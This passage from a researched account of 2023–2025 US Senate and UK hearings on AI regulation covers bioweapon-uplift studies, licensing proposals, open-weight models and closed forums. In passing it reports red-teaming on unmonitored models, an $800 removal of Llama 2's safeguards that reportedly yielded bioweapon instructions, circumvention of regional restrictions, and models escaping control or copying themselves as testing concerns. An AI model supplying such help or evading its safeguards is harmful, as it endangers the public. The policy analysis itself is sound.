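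### The claim and the study behind it

Amodei said that some steps in making a biological weapon require specialised knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in a textbook, which helps keep the public safe. Anthropic had studied whether AI models could supply that knowledge and found that they could for some steps, but incompletely and unreliably. He saw a "substantial risk" that models would fill in all the missing pieces if the trend continued for two to three years.

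In his written testimony, Amodei described this as the risk if nobody put appropriate safeguards in place. He left that condition out of his opening remarks, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript. By the end of the hearing he had restored it, but he sounded more certain. He told the senators to aim for "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024" and said that without restraints, "we're going to have a really bad time". A listener could easily have taken this as a prediction of attacks, but his written claim was about how many people would have the technical ability to carry out an attack, not how many would try.

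Amodei described the study only "at a very coarse level of detail". He told the senators that it had taken six months, that biosecurity experts had worked on it, and that the officials Anthropic had briefed all found the results disquieting. He offered to brief any senator more fully in private.

Anthropic published a little more the next day in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023). It had spent more than 150 hours with experts on red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful behaviour out of a model. They used a version of the model without the monitoring that Anthropic applied to its public product. The model sometimes gave accurate and detailed answers at an expert's level, and there were signs that larger models did better. Anthropic thought that a model could already help an attacker more than the internet alone, but that the effect was "likely small today".

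The best account of the method is in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific*, in which Casagrande (2023) told Senator Chuck Schumer that December how his firm had tested models as a contractor for Anthropic. He did not mention Amodei's testimony, but the dates and the client match, so this was very probably the same study. The firm wrote several dozen questions covering the whole path to a weapon and asked each at least ten times, because a model's answers vary. The models often made things up, but they answered almost every question correctly at least some of the time. Older versions did significantly worse, which is the most direct support for Amodei's extrapolation.

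Casagrande also acknowledged that the tests did not show whether the knowledge alone would help an attacker, or whether a search engine or a library would have served as well. In a small follow-up experiment by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, teams planned an attack on paper. Those with a model did significantly better on the operational side but not on the science. He wrote that nobody had yet run a large enough comparison to settle the question. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* makes this comparison with existing resources a principle of test design.

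Anthropic withheld the questions, answers and scores with good reason, since publishing them might have helped the people it was worried about. But the senators then had to take the central finding on trust, and none of them probed it at the hearing. They could have asked how often the model was right, or how it compared with a search engine, and Amodei could probably have answered without revealing anything dangerous. Bengio and Russell couldn't assess the finding either, because they were computer scientists without expertise in biological weapons.

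### What Amodei asked Congress to do

Amodei first recommended that the United States secure the AI supply chain, which includes the equipment that makes chips, the chips, and the trained models on companies' servers. He considered these easier to control than software because they pass through bottlenecks. Export restrictions are the obvious tool for equipment and chips. For the models, he proposed strict cybersecurity standards to make theft by foreign governments or criminal groups harder. He argued that a secure lead over other countries would give the United States time to impose strict rules on its own companies. Anthropic would profit if the government held back foreign competitors, although it would also have to pay for the security.

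Hawley was more interested in American dependence on Asia. He asked whether Congress should restrict components made in China, and Amodei said he didn't know much about that and worried more about where American products ended up. They agreed about Taiwan, where manufacturers handle a very large share of AI chips. Amodei thought moving production to the United States would take perhaps five to seven years, and he expected the dangerous models to arrive sooner.

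His second proposal was compulsory testing and auditing. A new model would have to pass safety tests before release and at checkpoints during training, so that its developer could catch dangerous abilities early. Outside organisations and the government's own national security experts would run some of the tests. The tests would first cover biological, cyber and radiological dangers, and could later cover bias, privacy or a model's ability to escape human control. Amodei warned that this might slow AI development substantially, but said the slowdown might be necessary. He also agreed with Blumenthal that regulators needed a way to recall models that passed the tests and later proved unsafe.

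Altman had asked for a new agency. In writing, Amodei instead suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal body that specialises in measurement. At the hearing he said he would accept a new agency or an existing one, as long as it happened fast. NIST is not a regulator, so Congress would still have had to give somebody the power to keep a model that failed testing off the market.

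Finally, he asked Congress to fund the science of measurement. He said it was hard to find all of a model's bad behaviours without releasing it widely, and that a wide release creates the risk. Congress could fund NIST and the proposed National AI Research Resource, which would let researchers outside the companies study these dangers. He told Blumenthal that without good measurements, regulation would be "a rubber stamp".

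Amodei wanted Congress to make models pass tests, although he said these were in their infancy and, by his own forecast, there were only two or three years to develop them. He proposed starting with a few tests and adding more as the science improved. Blumenthal, who had discussed Anthropic's study with him privately, understood that another company had given the same job to graduate students, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed that testers needed a high level of expertise, but he thought it mattered more that the rules could change. He compared regulators to people in the first years of flight, who knew very little about why planes crashed.

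### Hawley and Google's stake

Hawley first asked who owned Anthropic. Amodei could not remember the size of Google's stake and guessed "low double digits". Hawley cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million for at least 10 percent, which Amodei said sounded broadly correct. Amodei added that Google had no board seats and that the relationship was mainly about hardware, since the investment came with a commitment to spend money on cloud computing. Some of Google's money would therefore presumably return to it.

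Hawley compared this with Microsoft's reported stake of nearly 49 percent in OpenAI. He had already complained that Google, Microsoft and Meta, which had dominated the internet, were now taking over AI. He asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening "at the present time" and that he couldn't speak about the future. When Hawley asked whether Anthropic told its model not to help massive companies make a profit, Amodei talked about the written principles Anthropic used in training. Hawley replied that what counts as ethical depends on who controls the technology.

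In the same exchange, Amodei said under oath that Anthropic did not train on "publicly available information", and Hawley did not follow up. Amodei had been talking about privacy and presumably misspoke, since developers train large language models on huge amounts of public text. Anthropic later listed public information from the internet among the training data for its Claude 4 models.

Hawley's questions about control were fair but mostly about search and advertising. He never asked how Anthropic or Google might gain from the rules Amodei proposed. Compulsory tests, for instance, would be easier for a company that already ran them than for one starting from nothing.

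### Where Bengio and Russell went further

Both academics supported testing, and they also wanted a single agency and licensing. Bengio said that society should spend at least as much on making AI safe as on making it more capable. He also wanted allied governments to jointly oversee several secure laboratories that would develop defences against "rogue" AI. He said these laboratories should not be for-profit, which would have excluded Anthropic, although Amodei had justified building powerful models partly by the safety research this made possible. Bengio estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely. He did not explain the calculation at the hearing, and no senator asked him to.

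Russell wanted the government to pull a system from the market if it did certain things, such as copying itself or helping terrorists build biological weapons. The company could sell it again only after showing that it would never do so again. Some companies might go out of business, but he thought the threat would force them to understand their own products. He expected developers to argue that preventing such behaviour was too hard, and said, "This is no excuse." Amodei had told the senators several times that Anthropic's methods were not perfect. Taken literally, Russell's standard would probably have removed every chatbot then on sale after its first serious failure, because nobody could prove that a large language model would never repeat one.

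The three witnesses agreed more about open-weight models. Amodei thought that those released so far carried limited risks but that larger ones were heading down "a very dangerous path". A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor its use, change it or cut off a user, but it loses those powers once it publishes the weights. Bengio wanted governments to stop further releases of large models. Russell compared publishing a dangerous model to selling enriched uranium in supermarkets, and suggested that the seller should be partly liable. Amodei was describing a danger in the business model of Meta, a competitor that had no witness there to reply. Bengio's support is more persuasive because he had advocated open source throughout his career.

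Senators mostly used the academics to reinforce the warnings, and none asked either of them whether Amodei's forecast was sound. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked Russell whether the industry was mature enough to regulate itself, and he said no. Blumenthal asked the whole panel leading questions about the right to sue and compulsory incident reporting, and noted for the record that heads were nodding. When Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked about researchers' access to social media data, Bengio said that many academics had a reputation to protect and no commercial ties, which made them a good yardstick.

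### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

The early end of Amodei's period came in 2025. That May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Its policy requires these safeguards when a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability, or when the company has not yet established that the model is far enough below that level. *Activating ASL3 protections* states that Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Anthropic had therefore not ruled out the danger, which is a weaker finding than confirming it. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the lower standard.

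The new safeguards included programs that check conversations in real time and block some weapons-related content, as well as more than 100 security controls against theft. The safeguards used extra computing power and sometimes interfered with legitimate questions. Anthropic would be unlikely to accept these drawbacks if it did not believe in the danger, but this shows only what the company believed.

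Anthropic's evidence had become stronger, but it was still mostly about plans on paper. Its *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports that novices using Claude 3.7 Sonnet did somewhat better than people without AI, but that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. In later trials, described in Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used the next model, Claude Opus 4, without its safeguards scored much higher than those with only the internet, and their plans had far fewer critical failures. In a 2024 laboratory pilot with only eight participants, Claude made no detectable difference. The company called an AI-assisted biological attack a "low-probability/high-impact" scenario, a more restrained description than Amodei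 gave the Senate.

### What later experiments found

The main objection to Amodei's forecast is that a lack of information may not be what stops people from making biological weapons. Laboratory biology also depends on practical skills, such as keeping cells alive for weeks, which a novice may not learn from text. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this almost exactly two years after the hearing, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

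Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group got further through most of the individual steps, though, and the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models often recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Anthropic's condition about safeguards can't explain the result, because the models in the trial ran without the programs that block dangerous answers, called safety classifiers. But so few people finished that the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

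*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), however, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate on computer-based tasks as novices with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks with expert scores. Amodei was therefore largely right that models would soon give untrained people specialist knowledge, but in 2025 that knowledge did not clearly enable them to do the laboratory work. Anthropic had judged the risk real enough to act on, but these experiments did not show that a model could guide a novice through every step of making a weapon.

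Models improved a great deal in the following year, so the trial is weak evidence about the later part of Amodei's period. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) considered a different group of users, trained scientists. According to the company, its 2025 models had been "well below" the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it could no longer say the same of its newest ones.

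The same publication described five cases in which researchers had got around Anthropic's regional restrictions and used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. Two involved experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. In one, on bird flu, the researcher had access only to weaker models, and Anthropic judged that they gave mainly clerical help. The company did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and it said the cases were not evidence of imminent biological threats made possible by Claude. But Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who read the findings before publication, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models, Volz reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The users were working scientists, whereas Amodei had warned mainly about people who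 lacked the expertise.

Many specialists now share Amodei's concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a poll of over 100 national security experts by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy percent thought that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would do so within two to three years. Amodei gave the Senate the same timeframe in 2023.

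## Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta before the Senate, and the closed forums, autumn 2023

By September 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley had heard Altman ask for licences and Amodei ask for compulsory tests. The two senators published a short framework for an AI law and called witnesses from Microsoft and Nvidia to discuss it on 12 September. A week later, Meta's chief AI scientist told another Senate committee that publishing models openly made AI safer. Between the two hearings, the heads of most of the big AI companies met senators in private.

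### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) dates the announcement to 8 September and reports that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the framework's five parts. Earlier witnesses had proposed some of them but not others:

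| Part | What it would do | Who had proposed it in May or July |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing by an independent oversight body | Make developers of powerful or high-risk models get a licence and accept audits | Altman, Marcus, Bengio and Russell |
| Legal accountability for harms | Let people sue AI companies, without the protection of Section 230 | Mainly the senators themselves; IBM opposed a new right to sue |
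| National security and international competition | Use export controls and sanctions to keep advanced AI from rival countries | Amodei |
| Transparency | Make companies disclose the limits of their models and label AI output | Montgomery and Marcus, and Altman in part |
| Protection of consumers and children | Add safeguards for consumers, especially children | Mainly the senators themselves |

Blumenthal told the September hearing that he could tie the framework's proposals to specific comments by Altman and other witnesses. That was largely true of licensing, but the senators went further than Altman had. The framework text quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) gives GPT-4 as an example of a model that would need a licence. Altman had not meant licensing to cover existing models such as GPT-4, which OpenAI was already selling. The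 text also covers models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, so the senators combined Altman's approach with IBM's focus on uses.

The new body's powers were less clear. According to Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI*, it could audit companies that applied for licences, but Akin's *Sens. Richard Bluementhal (D-CT) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) Unveil Bipartisan AI Framework* (2023) describes the main duty as registration. Altman had also blurred the distinction between licensing and registration in his written statement, and a bill would have had to settle it.

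### Microsoft on licences

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, endorsed nearly all of the framework. He asked Congress to require licences, overseen by an independent agency, for advanced models and high-risk uses. But he did not want one agency to do everything. He said the FDA, for instance, should keep approving medicines and would have to learn to assess AI itself.

Ossoff asked whether the licence would cover training a model, selling access to it or using it in a product. Smith said it should mostly be a licence to deploy, although developers might also have to tell an independent authority when a training run began and ended. He compared this to aviation, where the government certifies a new Boeing before an airline can fly it. Smith's proposal was clearer than Altman's, which had included a permit for development but no criteria for granting one. But a licence that applies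 only at release does not address the theft of a dangerous model before then.

Smith had more trouble saying which models a law should cover. Ossoff asked whether it should apply to the most powerful models of the moment or to any model above a fixed threshold. Smith called this one of the critical questions. He said an academic might build a small open-source model that does only four things well, and somebody might use it to create the next pandemic virus. A compute threshold would miss that model. He also warned against a licence so hard to get that only a few big companies could obtain one. He offered no definition that would solve both problems, and the senators had made no progress toward one since May.

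In 2023 Smith was the most senior company witness to support a specific licensing proposal that senators had already written. When he returned to the Senate in 2025, he argued against requiring approval before release.

### Safety brakes

Smith also wanted "safety brakes" for AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as the electrical grid, the water supply or all the self-driving cars on the roads. He compared them to a household circuit breaker, which cuts the power when something goes wrong. He suggested putting the brakes in the model, the application built on it, the data centre, or all three.

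A circuit breaker can trip automatically because engineers know how much current is too much. An AI system that runs a grid badly may look normal until the damage starts, and switching it off may cause a blackout unless people can take over. No senator asked Smith what would trigger the brake or who would control it. Still, the proposal had the advantage that operators could test a brake on a particular system, whereas nobody had a reliable test for whether a general-purpose model was safe.

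Smith also wanted rules for data centres. Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Holds Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023) records Smith's call to license the cloud providers that run AI models. He told Blackburn that these providers should have to know who their customers are, as banks do. Microsoft, one of the largest cloud providers, would have had to follow these rules, but could have afforded compliance more easily than a small competitor.

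### Hawley's questions about children and China

Hawley was more interested in what Microsoft was already doing. He asked about the minimum age for Bing Chat, the company's chatbot, which he thought was 13. Smith couldn't remember exactly but accepted the figure. Hawley asked him to commit to raising it and to checking users' ages properly, citing a New York Times journalist whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife.

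Smith replied that only about 20,000 people had access to the chatbot then, that the journalist had spent two hours trying to break it, and that Microsoft had fixed the problem the next day. He said he did not want to stop an eighth grader from using AI to learn algebra. Hawley said he did not want children to be Microsoft's "guinea pig" and asked why parents should trust the company. Smith said he was not asking for trust and added, "That's why you have a licensing obligation," but Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed.

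Supporting a future licence did not require Microsoft to do anything that day. Hawley was asking for a change that the company could have made without Congress, and Smith promised only to discuss it with colleagues. In October 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

Hawley then asked whether Microsoft should close its research centres in China. Smith said that China accounted for 1.5 percent of the company's revenue and that Microsoft tightly limited the use of its facial recognition there. He argued that an American firm operating in China was better off keeping its data with Microsoft than with a Chinese company. Hawley had also asked about a database of ten million faces that Microsoft released in 2016. He said China had used it to train surveillance software. Smith was not familiar with that and promised to send information. Hawley put further questions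 to him in writing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee.

### Nvidia on why nobody can contain AI

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, doubted that governments could contain the technology. Researchers had published the algorithms, he said, and people could send the software around the world "at the press of a button". He told Ossoff that the parameters of most models, even very large ones, would fit on a large USB drive. He said American rules might drive developers to build their models elsewhere. He therefore thought governments could regulate how people use and deploy models but would find it hard to regulate their creation. He accepted that AI services in high-risk sectors might need stricter licences.

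Dally also said that no country or company "controls a chokepoint to AI development". Amodei had argued the opposite about chips to the same subcommittee seven weeks earlier. Blumenthal pointed out that the Biden administration had restricted sales of some advanced chips to China in October 2022. Dally answered that companies in Asia and Europe also made AI chips and would sell to anyone Nvidia could not supply. He said programmers would then write software for those chips, and the United States would lose its lead.

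Dally was right about finished models, which are files that anyone can copy. He was less convincing about chips, because Nvidia made most of the chips that companies used to train large models in 2023. His point about software shows that export controls may do harm in the long term, but not that they can't work. No senator asked him how many sales Nvidia stood to lose from the controls.

Smith openly disagreed with Dally. He said he did not want to look back after retiring and excuse a harmful sale by saying that someone else would have made it. He suggested that the government could let Nvidia export chips to a country it had concerns about if the chips went to a trusted, licensed data centre that checked its customers. The scheme could have brought Microsoft business, but it was also more specific than Dally's call for balance.

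Dally called uncontrollable artificial general intelligence "science fiction, not reality". Blumenthal replied that science fiction has a way of coming true. Dally said people would stay in control as long as they kept a human between an AI system's output and anything that could cause grievous harm. This is sensible advice for a power company, but it doesn't help when the human wants to do the harm, as in Amodei's warning about biological weapons. It also relies on every company choosing to keep people involved, even when its competitors save money by removing them.

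### Hartzog and half measures

The third witness, Woodrow Hartzog, teaches law at Boston University. He said AI policy so far had consisted largely of industry-led "half measures", and discussed three. Transparency shows people how a system works but doesn't stop anyone from using it to cause harm. Companies can try to reduce bias, but people disagree about what fairness means, and a system that works equally well on everyone can still be a better tool for surveillance. Ethical principles are easy to adopt, but companies have little reason to give up money for them.

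He added audits, assessments and certifications to the list. He considered them necessary, but said that companies turn them into box-ticking and that "a checklist is no match for the staggering fortune" available to those who exploit people's data. This challenged Altman and Amodei, who had both relied on audits.

Hartzog wanted Congress to regulate how companies design their systems, as product liability law does, and to impose duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that customers could not sign away. He also wanted lawmakers to ask whether some systems should exist at all. He favored banning emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing and social scoring.

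Hartzog's phrase "half measures" was more popular than his proposals. Smith told the senators that this was no time for half measures, and Blumenthal closed the hearing by promising full measures. Hirono, however, said she didn't know what the term meant for something as widespread as AI. Smith replied that Congress would have to define it, but that everybody could surely agree half measures weren't good enough. Hartzog later defined a half measure as one that is necessary but not sufficient, creates an illusion of having done enough, and leaves the business model intact. By that standard, the framework's transparency rules were a half measure, but its right to sue was not. The bans Hartzog proposed would have been easier to apply to a facial recognition system than to a general-purpose model with thousands of legal uses.

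Two of the three witnesses that day worked for companies. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six of the subcommittee's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024, which included 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry, and she argues that their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. Dally's claim that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle" fits her argument well, but the July panel of two academics and one company executive fits her finding about the participants less well.

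### Meta's case for open models

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, appeared before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 September. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The hearing gave Meta a chance to answer Bengio's call in July to end releases of large open-weight models.

LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, named safety and access as the two defining issues and argued that openness helped with both, though he did not think every model should be open. If companies share their models, he argued, outside researchers can find flaws and help fix them, and small firms and universities can build on models they could never afford to train. He compared this to the internet, which runs largely on open-source software, and said a shared foundation would let American developers improve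 faster than their adversaries.

Ossoff asked LeCun what he wanted from Congress. LeCun said that lawmakers should neither require openness nor let it be "regulated out of existence". He expected AI assistants to handle all of people's dealings with the digital world within a decade or two, and to contain all human knowledge. He thought it would be too dangerous for one company to own such a system, because the system would need to reflect many languages and cultures. This argument about power doesn't depend on how much openness improves security, so it would still hold if open models helped some criminals. Congress would then have to weigh that danger against the danger of a single owner.

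Senators and the other witnesses raised objections. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who chaired the committee, said that talk of democratising access reminded him of social media companies in the late 1990s, which had promised to add guardrails later. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, agreed that openness helped spread basic technology but doubted that it was the best way to reduce harm from powerful models. OpenAI let outsiders use ChatGPT through an interface it controlled, so it could set rules and keep out users in China. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, asked about Meta's partnership with the Chinese company Alibaba. LeCun said that Meta did not operate in China, but that Alibaba offered Meta's Llama 2 model on its cloud services outside the country. This counted against his claim that openness kept America ahead, because a Chinese competitor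 was already making money from the model.

### What LeCun said about Llama's safety

Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, asked whether any developer's safety team could judge if a model was safe to release. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) prints LeCun's answer in full. LeCun said Meta had given the first Llama model only to vetted researchers and had barred commercial use. For Llama 2, it had removed the most toxic material from the training data. A team separate from the developers had spent thousands of hours trying to make the model misbehave, and hackers had tested it at the DEF CON conference. He said people had been able to download other large language models for about three years, and "the harm has not materialized so far".

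LeCun did not mention that somebody had leaked the first Llama model online in March 2023, about a week after Meta released it, so that anyone could download it without being vetted. Blumenthal and Hawley had written to Meta about the leak in June, but no member of the Intelligence Committee raised it. The leak was relevant to Heinrich's question because it showed that Meta could not enforce its conditions on a model once it had handed over the weights. The absence of visible harm was better evidence for LeCun's side, although it was weak evidence about the more capable models that had worried Amodei.

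Warner asked all three witnesses whether the public should trust companies to do all the testing. LeCun answered that this was why regulations existed for products such as driver assistance and medical image analysis. Warner took him to mean that companies should otherwise decide for themselves. Benjamin Jensen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, wanted something like an FDA for AI, possibly as an extension of NIST. Ding suggested that laboratories let outside researchers study a model at several points during training, so they could see dangerous abilities develop.

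LeCun was less helpful on policy. Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, asked whether Meta would support his bill requiring companies to test AI for harmful bias. LeCun agreed with its principles but did not know the details, and offered to put Wyden in touch with colleagues. He gave a similar reply when Angus King, a Maine independent, asked about Section 230. Meta sent the committee written answers the following January.

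### LeCun on runaway AI

Elsewhere LeCun had attacked fears that AI might escape human control. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* describes a public message to Hinton, Bengio and Russell in which he argued that the most dangerous outcome would be a few companies controlling AI, and that regulation could cause it. At the hearing, he gave senators the technical reasons for his view of runaway AI, though he did not discuss the subject directly.

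He said that language models' fluency made them seem more intelligent than they were. They could not plan or reason, and mostly retrieved and adapted plans from their training data. A child could learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher, but no robot could. He expected systems that could plan in the real world to arrive over the next decade, and said that their designers would build in goals and guardrails, making them more controllable than current models.

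This was a reasonable case that the models of 2023 would not take over, but it did not answer Bengio, who was worried about later systems. LeCun told Ossoff that in a decade or two people might have AI assistants smarter than they were. Whether such systems would be safe then depends on his claim that designers will be able to control them, and he offered no evidence for it beyond his own research plans. His forecast about reasoning also soon looked outdated, because in September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a language model that it had trained to work through problems step by step before answering.

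### Schumer's closed forums

The largest gathering of AI executives in Washington that autumn was a forum, not a hearing. Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who led the Senate, held the first of nine AI Insight Forums on 13 September, the day after Smith and Dally testified (Miller, 2023, in *Transcript*). He organised them with Heinrich and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana.

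Schumer invited 22 guests to the first forum. They included Altman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Bill Gates, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Union leaders, civil rights advocates and a few researchers also took part. More than 60 senators attended, and Schumer closed the session to reporters and the public. Smaller forums on subjects such as jobs, elections, copyright and national security then ran until 6 December.

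Many guests left written statements, which Schumer's office published. Casagrande's statement for the December forum on AI risk described testing Anthropic's models. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Aleksander Mądry of OpenAI, Bengio and Russell also attended that forum, as did Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic by default. Bourgon's statement urged governments to build the ability to halt AI development worldwide. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and investor, argued instead for regulating applications and protecting open-source developers. Meta published Zuckerberg's remarks from the first forum, in which he named safety and access as the two defining issues. LeCun named the same two before the Intelligence Committee six days later, so he was presenting the company's position as well as his opinion as a scientist.

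Hawley refused to attend, asking why senators would invite the world's biggest monopolists to advise them and then shut out the public. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that billionaires could lobby senators without facing questions, since senators mostly had to listen and could submit questions only in writing. At the September hearing, Hawley thanked Smith for answering in public and said, "that's the way that this ought to be done."

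Schumer answered that people speak more frankly without cameras and that senators needed to learn about AI before they could write laws. Committees would still hold open hearings. Blumenthal also saw the forums as an addition to his own work, and hoped the guests would later testify to his subcommittee.

### Closed meetings as evidence

A private meeting can be the right place for some information, such as the details of Anthropic's biological weapons study. Executives may also admit more doubt when competitors and journalists aren't listening. But most of what the forums covered was not secret.

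Guests at the forums took no oath, and no official transcript exists. The law on false statements to Congress probably did not apply, because the majority leader, not a committee, had called the meetings. Outsiders can check a company's prepared position in the written statements, but not how its representative responded to disagreement.

At the first forum, according to press reports based on people in the room, Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry, said that his organisation had spent about $800 to remove Llama 2's safeguards and had then obtained instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that people could already find such information online. An open hearing would have let biologists test both claims by checking the instructions against public sources. Six days later, LeCun described Llama 2's safety testing in front of the press, but nobody asked him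 how easily a user could remove the safeguards.

The best-known result of the first forum came when Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. Senators learned very little from this, because Meta and Anthropic could both say yes while disagreeing about whether anyone should publish a powerful model. Warner told the Intelligence Committee the following week that nobody at the forum had begun by defining the terms. King, who had been impressed by the guests, asked LeCun, Ding and Jensen to send him a list of four things Congress should address. He said senators couldn't begin to write legislation until they knew what problem they were trying to solve.

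### The framework, the roadmap and the 2025 bill

Kennedy had predicted in September that Congress would take "baby steps". He did not think it was nearly ready to write "a bill that looks like somebody designed it on purpose". Blumenthal's end-of-2023 deadline passed without a bill covering the whole framework. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still listed the framework as not enacted in September 2024. In December 2023, Hawley tried to pass one part of the framework, a bill to deny generative AI Section 230 protection, by unanimous consent, but Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, blocked it by objecting.

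The forums led to a roadmap that Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published on 15 May 2024. The four senators proposed raising federal spending on non-military AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year. On regulation, they mostly asked Senate committees to consider bills, work out when the government should require tests before release, and study the differences between open and closed models. They did not propose a licensing agency, which was a retreat from the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, although Altman, Smith, Bengio and Russell had all supported licences in public hearings. Civil society groups complained that the roadmap gave the industry money and left the rules for later. The Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI law.

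Hawley and Blumenthal tried again on 29 September 2025 with the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which runs the national nuclear laboratories. Developers would have to take part and give the department information about their models, including the weights on request. A company that deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Officials would test for dangers such as loss of control and use by hostile governments, then send Congress a plan for permanent oversight.

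The new bill specified details that witnesses had left open in 2023. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the kind of compute threshold that Altman had called the easiest option. By outside estimates, GPT-4, which the senators had used as an example in 2023, was trained with about a fifth of that amount and would have been exempt. Like Smith, the senators applied the main restriction to deployment. The bill would require testing, as Amodei had wanted, but it set no pass mark, so a developer could comply even if the results were alarming. The Senate did not vote on the bill in 2025.

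## Company witnesses on AI safety before UK committees, 2023–2024

On 12 September 2023, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee held the first public session of its inquiry into large language models. The committee wanted to know how these models would develop over the next three years and whether the government was ready for them. In March the government had decided against creating an AI regulator and instead expected existing regulators, such as those for medicines and data protection, to apply five general principles in their own fields. By November it was concentrating on the most powerful models. It hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and set up the AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities.

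Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative, chaired the committee. Its members asked about open models in session after session because the companies disagreed about them and each company's view tended to match its commercial interests.

### Stability AI and the dispute over open models

The first witness from an AI company was Ben Brooks, head of public policy at Stability AI, a British company best known for the image generator Stable Diffusion. The Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 12 September records his estimate that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to develop, which he called "an insurmountable barrier to entry". Small firms and independent researchers could overcome that barrier by building on open models that others had paid to train. Brooks said that weak competition policy had already left the world with one search engine, two social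 media platforms and three cloud computing providers. He asked the government to make "open innovation and competition in AI an explicit policy objective". Stability AI published open models, so it stood to gain from this policy.

Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning on the same panel, said the big technology companies wanted closed systems because they didn't want anyone to disrupt their business. He warned of "a very serious danger of regulatory capture", but he also thought the security worries about open models were serious.

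On 8 November, the committee heard from two organisations that support open models, Mozilla.ai and Hugging Face, and from two specialists in testing. Baroness Harding of Winscombe asked how far the arguments for closed models were commercial self-interest, and whether those for open models were "also entirely self-serving" (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023).

Adriano Koshiyama, whose firm Holistic AI audits AI systems, answered that a client, a big IT company, had wanted to make a case for closed systems, and he had tried to find one. He thought of facial recognition software that anyone could download. Academics had shown years earlier that it was biased, but nobody had fixed it and people were still using it. A company selling a closed product could pay outsiders to test it and accept liability if it failed. This was a good argument, even though the client had chosen its conclusion first.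 Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face told the members that regulators should always be somewhat sceptical of evidence from industry, and acknowledged that she was speaking from industry herself.

### Meta and Microsoft on licences

On 14 November, Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, appeared with Owen Larter, a director of public policy in Microsoft's responsible AI office.

In the *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for that day, Larter proposed much the same rules as Smith had to the US Senate. Both wanted existing regulators to oversee applications, and both wanted to require licences for frontier models and the data centres that run them. Larter limited the model licence to systems more capable than those of 2023. Developers would have to show that they had tested each system thoroughly and protected it from theft.

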